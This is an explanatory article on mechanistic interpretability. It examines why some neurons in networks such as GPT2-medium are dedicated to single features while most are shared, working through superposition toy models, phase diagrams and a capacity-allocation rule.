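# Why some features get dedicated neurons while most share them

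## Features, neurons and what it means for a neuron to be dedicated

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers, and each neuron in a layer produces one number in that layer's list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, would find their work much easier if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red in a picture or French in a text. Some neurons do, but in language models they seem to be rare, and many of the others respond to several things with no obvious connection. Why a few things get their own neuron while most share is still an open question.

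GPT2-medium, a small language model by present standards, has both dedicated and shared neurons. It reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and predicts, after each one, which token comes next. It has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found one that activates, to a good approximation, if and only if the previous token contains a comma. They then searched for similar neurons by labelling every token by a property of the token before it and measuring how much of the variation in each neuron's activation the label explained. They found many more, most often in layers 4 to 6. As far as this kind of test can show, a short description is enough to predict when the comma neuron is active.

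A neuron picked at random will most likely look quite different. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the total input to each neuron over 100 million tokens. For the typical neuron, the values form something very close to a bell curve, with no skew and a kurtosis (a measure of how much of a distribution lies in rare extreme values) of about 3, the same as a Gaussian. The values vary a little on nearly all text, and no separate group of texts sets the neuron off. The few neurons that recur in independently trained copies of the model, 1,253 of the 98,304 by one threshold, usually have negative values and occasionally very positive ones, as a detector for something rare would. Adding up many small unrelated contributions produces a bell curve, so the shape fits the idea of a neuron that mixes many things. It doesn't prove it, since a single quantity that varies smoothly from text to text could have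 the same shape.

### What one neuron reads and writes

GPT2-medium is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") then works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP part, which computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

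Here x is a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the current token in its context. W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and b_in and b_out are vectors of learned constants. The function σ acts separately on each of the 4,096 numbers in W_in x + b_in. In GPT2 it is the GELU function, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. GELU is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z, with a smooth transition between them.

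Neuron j has a row of W_in, written w_in, as its input weights, and these determine which inputs activate it. Its activation is the single number a_j = σ(w_in · x + b), where b is the neuron's entry in b_in. Its output weights are a column of W_out, a fixed vector of 1,024 numbers. The output of the whole MLP is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the constant b_out. So the match between x and a neuron's input weights controls how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the output.

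For the comma neuron, x must already contain some information about the previous token. An MLP processes each position separately, so an earlier attention layer must have added that information to x. The input weights pick it out from everything else in x.

A layer adds its output vector to the residual stream, the running sum that every attention and MLP part adds to and every later part reads from. After the last layer, the model rescales this sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A neuron can therefore affect the prediction in two ways. Later layers may use its output in further computation, or its output weights may directly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens through the unembedding.

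### Features as directions

The usual term for what has so far been called a "thing" is "feature", and nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of the present theory. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as a feature just as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network may well pick up on properties that nobody has understood yet. The definition they had in mind while writing is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, which is awkward when asking why some features get neurons, because the definition assumes that all of them would if the network were big enough. It is safer here to define a feature more loosely, as a property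 of the input, or of the coming output, that the network represents. Examples are "this text is Python code" and "the next token is a year".

A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic, or clean, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Whether features count as unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to both cats and dogs looks monosemantic to someone thinking of mammals and polysemantic to someone thinking of species. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that the field uses several criteria for cleanness, and that the same unit can meet some and fail others.

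Most theories of the subject assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If feature 1 has the value f₁ and the direction w₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A feature has a dedicated neuron in the special case where its direction lies along that neuron's axis and no other feature uses that neuron.

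In some parts of a network, the choice of axes doesn't matter. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If you apply an invertible linear transformation to all of them and undo it in the weights that take them as input, the model behaves exactly as before, even though every coordinate now means something different. They describe such a space as having no privileged basis, and they put the residual stream in the same class. The hidden layer of an MLP is different because σ acts on each coordinate separately. If you rotate the activations there, σ acts along different directions, so the model computes something else. This makes the axes special and is a possible reason for features to line up with them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. It is also why Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes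 of a privileged basis.

### Two ways for a neuron to respond to several features

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B. We leave out the gate for now, so a neuron's value can be negative. In the simplest arrangement, A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0, 1). The first neuron then carries only A and the second carries only B, so both are clean.

Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives A the direction (0.71, 0.71) and B the direction (−0.71, 0.71). A alone then raises the activation of both neurons, while B alone lowers the first and raises the second. Each neuron responds to both features, so both are polysemantic, and anyone who studied them one at a time would conclude that the layer had mixed A with B.

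Yet this mixing loses no information. Suppose A has the value 2 and B the value 1. The two neurons then have activations of 0.71 and 2.12. Multiplying these by the two entries of A's direction and adding the results recovers A: 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The same calculation with B's direction gives −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. This recovery is exact (up to rounding) for any pair of values, because the two directions are still at right angles. Each feature therefore has its own direction, but neither has a dedicated neuron.

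A feature has a dedicated dimension when its direction is orthogonal to the directions of all other features. It has a dedicated neuron when that direction also lies along one neuron's axis. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree example to explain that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system, while the angles between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

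Overlapping directions can also make neurons polysemantic. If the same two-neuron layer represents three features, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. Total overlap between three directions of equal length is smallest when they are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, as in (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, with the value 1, reading the first gives −0.5 instead of 0. This kind of error is called interference. Setting negative results to zero removes this error and recovers each feature perfectly as long as only one appears at a time. If all three appear together at equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present, so no way of reading the layer can tell the two cases apart.

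The first feature in this example points along the first neuron's axis, but the neuron is still polysemantic because the other two features also affect its activation. So a neuron isn't dedicated just because a feature lines up with its axis either. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as how much of a dimension it has to itself, from 0 to 1. Each feature in the rotated pair has a capacity of 1, and each of the three overlapping features has a capacity of two thirds.

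Features are in superposition when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions, and so has to give some of them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which requires both overlap and accurate recovery and can also apply to a set of features no larger than the number of dimensions. Superposition becomes more advantageous as the number of dimensions grows, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features with overlapping directions can interfere with each other, but interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, because sparse features are rarely active together.

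A polysemantic neuron alone doesn't show which of the two arrangements produced it. If the features are only rotated, some rotation of the layer's activations will give each feature its own axis, but no rotation can do this if there are more features than dimensions. This would be easy to check if the features were known, but nobody has a list of them for a real language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still places superposition among the field's hypotheses.

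The distinction also limits what some well-known experiments can show. In the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a small network compresses a set of artificial features through a narrow hidden layer and tries to reconstruct them. The network ignores each feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it a dedicated dimension. The hidden layer has no activation function, so if W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, which contains the directions' lengths and overlaps. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves this product unchanged because WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW. A dedicated dimension can therefore point in any direction without affecting the output, as long as the other feature directions rotate with it. This makes the experiment evidence about which features stop sharing a dimension, but not about whether any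 of them would get a neuron.

### Four explanations

A complete account of clean neurons must therefore explain both why a feature has a dimension to itself and why that dimension lies along a neuron's axis. The four main explanations don't all address both questions.

According to the importance explanation, a feature gets its own dimension when errors in representing it add so much to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, that sharing the dimension would raise the loss overall. The gate explanation is that a feature lines up with a neuron when the network needs the nonlinear function σ to compute it, because σ acts on each neuron separately. The output role explanation is that some neurons are dedicated because their output weights act directly on the model's prediction, either raising or lowering the scores of a related group of tokens or changing how confident the prediction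 is. According to the training history explanation, much of this is accidental, because random initial weights and the course of training leave one feature on a neuron where no other happened to settle.

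## The importance explanation: when a small model stops sharing a dimension

According to the importance explanation, features share a dimension when the interference between them adds less to the model's loss than leaving one out would. The simplest version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model is small enough that we can work out this comparison by hand.

### A network that compresses its input

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The frequency of a feature, the share of inputs on which it is active, is then p = 1 − S. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input into a shorter list h = Wx, and the network tries to rebuild the input from h:

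x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, and b is a vector of learned constants, the biases. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The network uses the same direction to store the feature and to read it back, so the overlap between two directions, Wᵢ · Wⱼ, determines how much one feature disturbs the reading of the other. Training minimises a weighted squared error, averaged over inputs:

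L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance. Here the experimenter chooses it, and doubling it doubles the loss from the same error. In a real network, it would correspond to how much representing the feature accurately improves the predictions.

Two measurements show how a trained network represents a feature. The length of the feature's direction, Wᵢ, is close to 0 if the network does not represent the feature and close to 1 if it represents it fully. The sum of the squared projections of all other features' directions onto Wᵢ is zero if the feature has a dedicated dimension.

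### Why sharing needs the ReLU

Without the ReLU, the model is linear. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Saxe and others on linear networks to show that its loss behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first term of the loss feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second term is interference, which grows with every overlap between features.

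A linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are. Suppose it has one dimension and gives two features the weights 1 and −1. It stores x₁ − x₂, then reads back x₁ − x₂ for the first feature and x₂ − x₁ for the second, so the error on each feature is as large as the value of the other. The average squared value of a feature is p/3, so the total loss is (I₁ + I₂)p/3. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of only I₂p/3, which is smaller at any frequency. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because an active feature causes an error in the other's readout even when the other is absent. The loss from interference therefore falls exactly as fast as the loss from leaving a feature out. A different linear readout doesn't help either. For features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best one recovers half of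 each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features become.

The ReLU changes this. If only the first feature is active, the readings before the ReLU are x₁ and −x₁. The ReLU turns the second into zero, which is correct. Negative interference therefore costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, and if features are sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one. For an input with a single active feature of value 1, summed over which feature it is, the loss becomes

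Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With zero biases, only positive overlaps contribute to the second sum. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it lowers the feature's reading when the feature is present, so the network has to lengthen the feature's direction to compensate. Trained solutions therefore favour directions that point away from each other.

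### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one dimension, W is a pair of numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare three choices of W. W = [1, 0] gives the dimension to the first feature, W = [0, 1] gives it to the second, and W = [1, −1] makes them share it with opposite signs (an antipodal pair). We set the first feature's importance to 1, the second's to r, and both biases to zero.

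The dedicated choices cost whatever the missing feature would have contributed, so their losses are rp/3 and p/3. The antipodal pair makes no error unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². It then reads the larger feature as the difference between the two and the smaller as zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two such random values is 1/6, which gives

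L[1, 0] = rp/3, L[0, 1] = p/3, L[1, −1] = (1 + r)p²/6

The pair's loss contains p², while both dedicated losses contain only p. If each feature is active on half the inputs, the losses are as follows.

| Importance r of the second feature | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, −1] | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.050 | Dedicate to the first |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.063 | Share |
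| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 | Share |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.125 | Share |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.208 | Dedicate to the second |

The best choice changes at r = 1/3 and at r = 3. At r = 3, sharing the dimension and dedicating it to the second feature both give a loss of 0.167. Just below r = 3 the first feature has a full-length weight, and just above it the weight is zero. The lowest loss is continuous, but its slope jumps, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

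In general, sharing is best when r lies between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p. At p = 0.1 this range runs from 1/19 to 19, so one feature has to be 19 times as important as the other before it gets the dimension to itself. Allowing a bias helps the dedicated choices a little, because the network can then output the missing feature's average instead of zero. This lowers the loss for leaving out the first feature from p/3 to p/3 − p²/4. If the sharing pair's biases stay at zero, the upper threshold falls from 3 to 1.5 at p = 0.5, but only from 19 to 17.5 at p = 0.1.

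### What training finds

Gradient descent may not find the best of these solutions, so Elhage and colleagues also trained the network. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The resulting diagram has the three regions that the calculation predicts, in which the second feature is not represented, shares the dimension, or has it to itself. The transitions between regions mostly look sharp.

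Other researchers replicated the diagram. In comments published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. The general trade-off may well apply to other networks, but the boundaries will probably be in different places.

In another comment printed by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for all possible weights, again without biases. He found a phase missing from the three candidates, which he called "confused feature", when both features are important and frequent. Both weights are then about 0.71 with the same sign, and the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. He also found that in some places the best weights change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurry part of the trained diagram.

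*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) calculates that, for two equally important features, the confused solution gives way to the antipodal one at a sparsity of about 0.418, or a frequency of about 0.58. Neither solution gives a feature its own dimension, but this is largely because the model has no bias, so the result is weaker evidence against the importance explanation than it first appears. The confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as a dedicated dimension with a bias that fills in the other feature's average. With biases, the confused solution and the dedicated dimension are therefore tied at equal importance, and a small difference in importance is enough to favour the dedicated dimension.

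A single dimension is a harsh test in another way, since a feature can only have it if the network drops the other feature altogether. Three features in two dimensions are closer to the situation in a real layer. Here Elhage and colleagues compared four options for an "extra" feature of importance r beside two of importance 1. The network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the others and give the extra feature its own dimension. With zero biases, pairing the others costs p²/3, while pairing the extra feature with one of them costs (1 + r)p²/6. Among these options, the extra feature gets its own dimension as soon as r exceeds 1, at any frequency below 1. It no longer has to be 19 times as important as its rivals, because two less important features can share with each other instead. (The comparison leaves out the possibility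 of spreading all three over both dimensions.)

Larger runs follow the same order. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so that each feature was 70 percent as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the model represented more of them by placing less important features in antipodal pairs, while the most important features at first kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition, including the most important one. A run with 80 features, 20 dimensions and Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ gave essentially the same result. Importance therefore protects a feature from sharing over a range of sparsities, but not when all features are rare enough and far outnumber the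 dimensions.

### Frequency is not the same as importance

In the phase diagrams and the 20-feature run, all features have the same sparsity, so they all become rarer together. These runs therefore don't test whether common features get dedicated dimensions while rare ones share.

Frequency could matter in two ways. First, ignoring a feature with importance I and frequency p adds Ip/3 to the loss, so doubling either number doubles that loss. Second, a frequent feature is active alongside other features on more examples, so the same overlap adds more loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this second argument informally.

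The two-feature calculation shows that these effects can work against each other. If the features have frequencies p₁ and p₂, are active independently, and have importances I₁ and I₂, the antipodal pair costs p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6. Dropping the second feature costs I₂p₂/3. Both contain p₂, which cancels when we compare them, and the first feature gets the dimension to itself only if

I₁/I₂ > 2/p₁ − 1

The second feature's frequency makes no difference here, because a rare feature causes few collisions but the network also loses little by dropping it.

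Suppose the first feature is active on half the inputs, so the threshold is 3. If the second is equally frequent but a tenth as important, the ratio is 10 and the first gets a dedicated dimension. If the second is equally important but a tenth as frequent, the ratio is 1 and they share. In both cases, ignoring the first feature would add ten times as much loss as ignoring the second, but the first gets its own dimension only when the difference is in importance.

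Frequency matters more once features can have different partners. Suppose three equally important features share two dimensions, with one active on 50 percent of inputs and the other two on 5 percent each. Pairing the common feature with a rare one adds 0.0083 to the loss, pairing the two rare ones adds 0.0008, and dropping a rare feature adds 0.017. The loss is lowest when the common feature has its own dimension, only because it would interfere with a partner more often. Like the earlier calculations, this compares only a few arrangements with zero biases. It shows that a difference in frequency can be enough to favor a dedicated dimension, but training may not reliably produce one.

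The experiment by Elhage and colleagues that comes closest to testing frequency alone uses five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon and each has a capacity of two fifths of a dimension. They then changed the frequency of only one feature. When they made it more frequent, the other directions moved away and left it more room. When they made it rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched abruptly to two antipodal pairs, which left no capacity for the fifth feature.

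This supports the idea that a more frequent feature gets a larger share of a dimension. In the reported result, however, the denser feature gets extra room within a shared space, not a dedicated dimension. Raising a feature's frequency also increases both the loss at stake and the number of collisions, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them moved the other directions. Training in two dimensions was also difficult, and the researchers had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

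*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) comes closer to what is missing. It used almost the same network but weighted all errors equally and gave the features different frequencies. In one set of runs with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, frequency fell with rank as a power law, as word frequencies do. Liu, Liu and Gore also changed the weight decay, a setting that normally shrinks all weights slightly at each training step.

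With positive weight decay, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, with little interference. These were mostly the most frequent features. The loss was close to what it would be if the models had represented the most frequent features perfectly and ignored the rest. It differed slightly because the models didn't pick out exactly the most frequent ones. When Liu and colleagues reversed the weight decay so that it pulled each direction towards length 1, the models represented all the features with overlapping directions, though frequent features still tended to have longer ones.

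So frequency can decide which features get nearly clean dimensions even when importance is equal, but whether any do depends on how the model is trained. The two-feature model illustrates why. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which comes to λ for a dedicated dimension and 2λ for an antipodal pair. Raising λ shrinks the region where features share in both the trained and the calculated diagrams. For equally important features with zero biases and the loss used above, sharing gives a lower loss than a dedicated dimension only when λ is below p(1 − p)/3, and representing either feature lowers the loss only when λ is below p/3. At p = 0.5 these limits are 0.083 and 0.167, which leaves a wide range in which one feature has the dimension to itself. At p = 0.1 they are 0.030 and 0.033, so a slightly stronger penalty takes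 rare features almost directly from sharing a dimension to not being represented.

This makes it hard to apply the result to language models, which must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. In this respect, the models resemble their runs with overlapping features much more than the runs in which the most frequent features had nearly clean dimensions.

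### Which features appear together

The calculations so far assume that features activate independently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference that this assumption links. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network must avoid reading the other as present. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must recover both. For an antipodal pair, the ReLU completely removes alternating interference, so only simultaneous interference adds to the loss.

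The harm from sharing a dimension therefore depends on how often the pair's two features appear together. Two common features that never appear together can share a dimension without harming the model's performance, however important they are. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives n-grams, specific short sequences of tokens, as an extreme example, since different n-grams can be mutually exclusive.

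Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. When they put two sets of two features into two dimensions, the directions within a set came out at right angles if its features were always active together, and opposite if they were never active together. In a larger run, they put two sets of ten features into ten dimensions, with the features in each set appearing together. The directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. Whether a feature shares a dimension therefore depends on which other features it could share with, as well as on its own importance and frequency.

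### A dimension of its own, in any direction

All these results concern dedicated dimensions, not dedicated neurons, because rotating this model's hidden layer leaves the loss unchanged. This isn't visible in the one-dimensional examples, where every direction lies along the only axis. In the run with five dimensions, the most important feature could have the direction (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) with the same loss, so its importance doesn't make it line up with a neuron.

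## Capacity as a budget: an exact rule for who shares

For two or three features, you can list the possible arrangements and compare their losses, but a layer with thousands of dimensions has too many to list. Scherlis and colleagues instead treat the dimensions as a budget and ask how much of it each feature should get to minimize the loss.

### How to count a share of a dimension

If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

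Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so the denominator is at least as large as the numerator and Cᵢ lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the feature has a dedicated dimension. A feature with no direction, Wᵢ = 0, has a capacity of 0 by convention. In the earlier example of three evenly spaced directions, the formula gives each feature a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Two features can share one dimension unequally. For example, weights of 1 and −0.5 give capacities of 0.8 and 0.2.

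Shi and colleagues point out that this is the quantity Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i's true value and its reading along its own direction, before any nonlinearity. A capacity of 0.8 then means that this reading accounts for 80 percent of the feature's variance.

The capacities add up to at most D, the number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a short proof. Reading along a feature's own direction can't be better than the best linear reading, which accounts for a share hᵢ = Wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wᵢ of the feature's variance. (If WWᵀ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces it.) So Cᵢ is at most hᵢ, and the hᵢ add up to the rank of W, which is at most D.

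A network can also waste part of the budget. Two directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have capacities of 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of their two dimensions unused. Trained toy models seem to waste very little. *Spectral Superposition* reports 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, in which the total capacity was close to the number of dimensions.

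### Who gets how much

Suppose that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that for every division of the budget there is a matrix W that achieves it. The network then does best by using the whole budget. The best division depends on each feature's marginal value, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, which is how fast the loss falls as the feature's capacity increases.

If two features both have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, and the first has the higher marginal value, moving a little capacity from the second to the first lowers the loss. At the minimum no such move can help, so all features that share must have the same marginal value. We can think of this common value, P, as the price of capacity. A feature with a capacity of 0 has nothing to give up, and one with a capacity of 1 can't take any more, so their marginal values may differ from P. This gives three cases:

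| Capacity | Marginal value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cᵢ = 0 | At most P | Ignored |
| 0 < Cᵢ < 1 | Exactly P | Shares |
| Cᵢ = 1 | At least P | Dedicated dimension |

A feature therefore gets a dimension to itself if even the last bit of that dimension provides at least as much benefit as it would if given to a feature that shares. However useful a feature is overall, it will share if a tenth of a dimension already provides nearly all of its benefit.

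Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, each addition is worth less than the one before, so giving several features part of a dimension each can be the better allocation. If returns are increasing, two features with equal marginal values are in an unstable position, because moving capacity from one to the other increases the benefit of moving more in the same direction. Every feature then has either a whole dimension or nothing at the minimum of the loss.

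### A model with an exact solution

To calculate actual shares, we need a model whose loss we can write in terms of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues use one whose neurons square their input. The task is to compute

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

from N features, using only D neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k. The number vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it works differently from the importance in the previous section. There, importance weighted a feature's reconstruction error. Here it is the feature's coefficient in the answer that the network has to compute.

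The output contains each xᵢ² with the weight nᵢ = Wᵢ · Wᵢ, which should equal vᵢ. It also contains products of different features, xᵢxⱼ, which don't belong in the answer. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The factor k − 1 is the variance of xᵢ². It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally very large, as sparse features are. Fitting the wanted terms then matters more than avoiding the unwanted products, so features can overlap more.

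The capacity formula lets us replace the overlaps of feature i with nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ². This splits the loss into one part for each feature. For any given capacity, we can then find the best nᵢ, and the marginal value comes out as

2[(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ and returns diminish. If k is below 3, they increase. Setting the marginal value equal to the price, and writing the price as P = 2λ², gives

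Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

for k above 3. Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1, and λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D. A feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ is at least λ, and the network ignores it if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(k − 1). Scherlis and colleagues also prove that a matrix with these capacities and lengths always exists.

At k = 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, both terms of the loss have weight 2. The loss is then twice the squared distance between WᵀW and the diagonal matrix of importances. The best approximation with D dimensions keeps the D features with the largest importances and drops the rest, so no features share a dimension. The same is true when k is below 3.

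### Six features in three dimensions

Take three dimensions and six features with importances 4, 2, 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Importance | Capacity at k = 3 | Capacity at k = 11 | Capacity as k grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

At k = 11 the formula becomes Cᵢ = 1.25vᵢ/λ − 0.25. If the top two features take a dimension each and the last gets nothing, the other three share one dimension. Their capacities add up to 1.25 × 2.5/λ − 0.75, which equals 1 when λ is about 1.79.

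We can check this by comparing marginal values with the threshold, 2λ² ≈ 6.4. The last small amount of the second feature's dimension is worth 2 × 2² = 8, so that feature keeps the whole dimension. The first small amount of capacity for the weakest feature would be worth only 0.5, so that feature gets none. The total loss is 5.8, compared with 11.8 if the third dimension went entirely to the feature with importance 1.

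Kurtosis is easier to picture as a frequency. If a feature is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it takes a random value spread evenly between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p. A feature with a kurtosis of 3 is then active 60 percent of the time, and one with a kurtosis of 11 is active 16 percent of the time. In the example, the second feature loses its dedicated dimension once k passes 17, a frequency of about 11 percent. Its own usefulness hasn't changed, since vᵢ is still 2, but small shares of capacity have become more valuable to the other features, so it would have to be more useful to keep a whole dimension. The weakest feature starts to get capacity when k passes 44, a frequency of about 4 percent.

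As k grows without limit, the formula simplifies to Cᵢ = vᵢ/λ, up to a maximum of 1, where λ is the total importance of the features without a dedicated dimension, divided by the number of dimensions left for them. In the example, λ is 4.6/2 = 2.3, so the first feature keeps its own dimension however sparse the features become. More generally, if one feature has importance V and the other N − 1 each have importance 1, the first has its own dimension at any kurtosis once V reaches (N − 1)/(D − 1). This threshold is 2.5 for six features in three dimensions, and roughly a hundred when there are a hundred features per dimension.

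### Which conclusions carry over to other models

The three cases assume only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every division of capacity is achievable. They don't depend on squaring, or even on this definition of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues suggest hᵢ as an alternative, which gives the same capacities whenever the network uses the whole budget under the original definition. But the critical kurtosis of 3, the formula for Cᵢ, and the guarantee that a sufficiently important feature never shares all depend on the quadratic model.

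Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model with ReLU and GELU, changing the target function to match, to test how much of this still holds. The overall pattern was the same. When features were active often, a feature's capacity jumped from 0 to 1 as its importance increased. When features were sparse, capacity rose gradually.

They also trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues. In that model, capacity stayed close to one half over a wide range of importances and sparsities, presumably because features formed antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could be in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions. I would therefore not rely on the quadratic model's guarantee for important features.

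The two models also treat identical features differently. In the quadratic model with k above 3, N equally important features each get D/N of a dimension. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU model on 10,000 identical features with an average of 50 active at once, which corresponds to a kurtosis of about 360, far above the threshold. Narrow models nevertheless represented some features with directions of substantial length and practically ignored the rest. The network represented all of them only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

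So two features with the same importance and frequency can get very different capacities. The budget argument allows this if returns first increase and then diminish, because a very small share may then be useless while a larger one is worth having. But importance can't explain which of the identical features gets the larger share. That presumably depends on the initial weights and the course of training.

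The assumption of independent features may be harder to give up. If two features always have the same value, one direction can represent both perfectly, even though each has a capacity of only one half, and extra capacity for either would not reduce the loss. Shi and colleagues also discuss work by Prieto and others in which overlapping directions help the network reconstruct correlated features. In such cases, separating the directions raises capacity but may also raise the loss, which would break the first assumption. Features of text are often correlated. For example, a text in French is much more likely to mention Paris.

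The assumption that features have identical distributions matters less. If each feature has its own kurtosis kᵢ, the same derivation works with kᵢ in place of k, and a feature with kᵢ above 3 still gets a dedicated dimension only if vᵢ is at least λ. Frequency affects vᵢ because the model rescales every feature to variance 1. If features are equally strong when active, vᵢ is proportional to the feature's original coefficient multiplied by its frequency.

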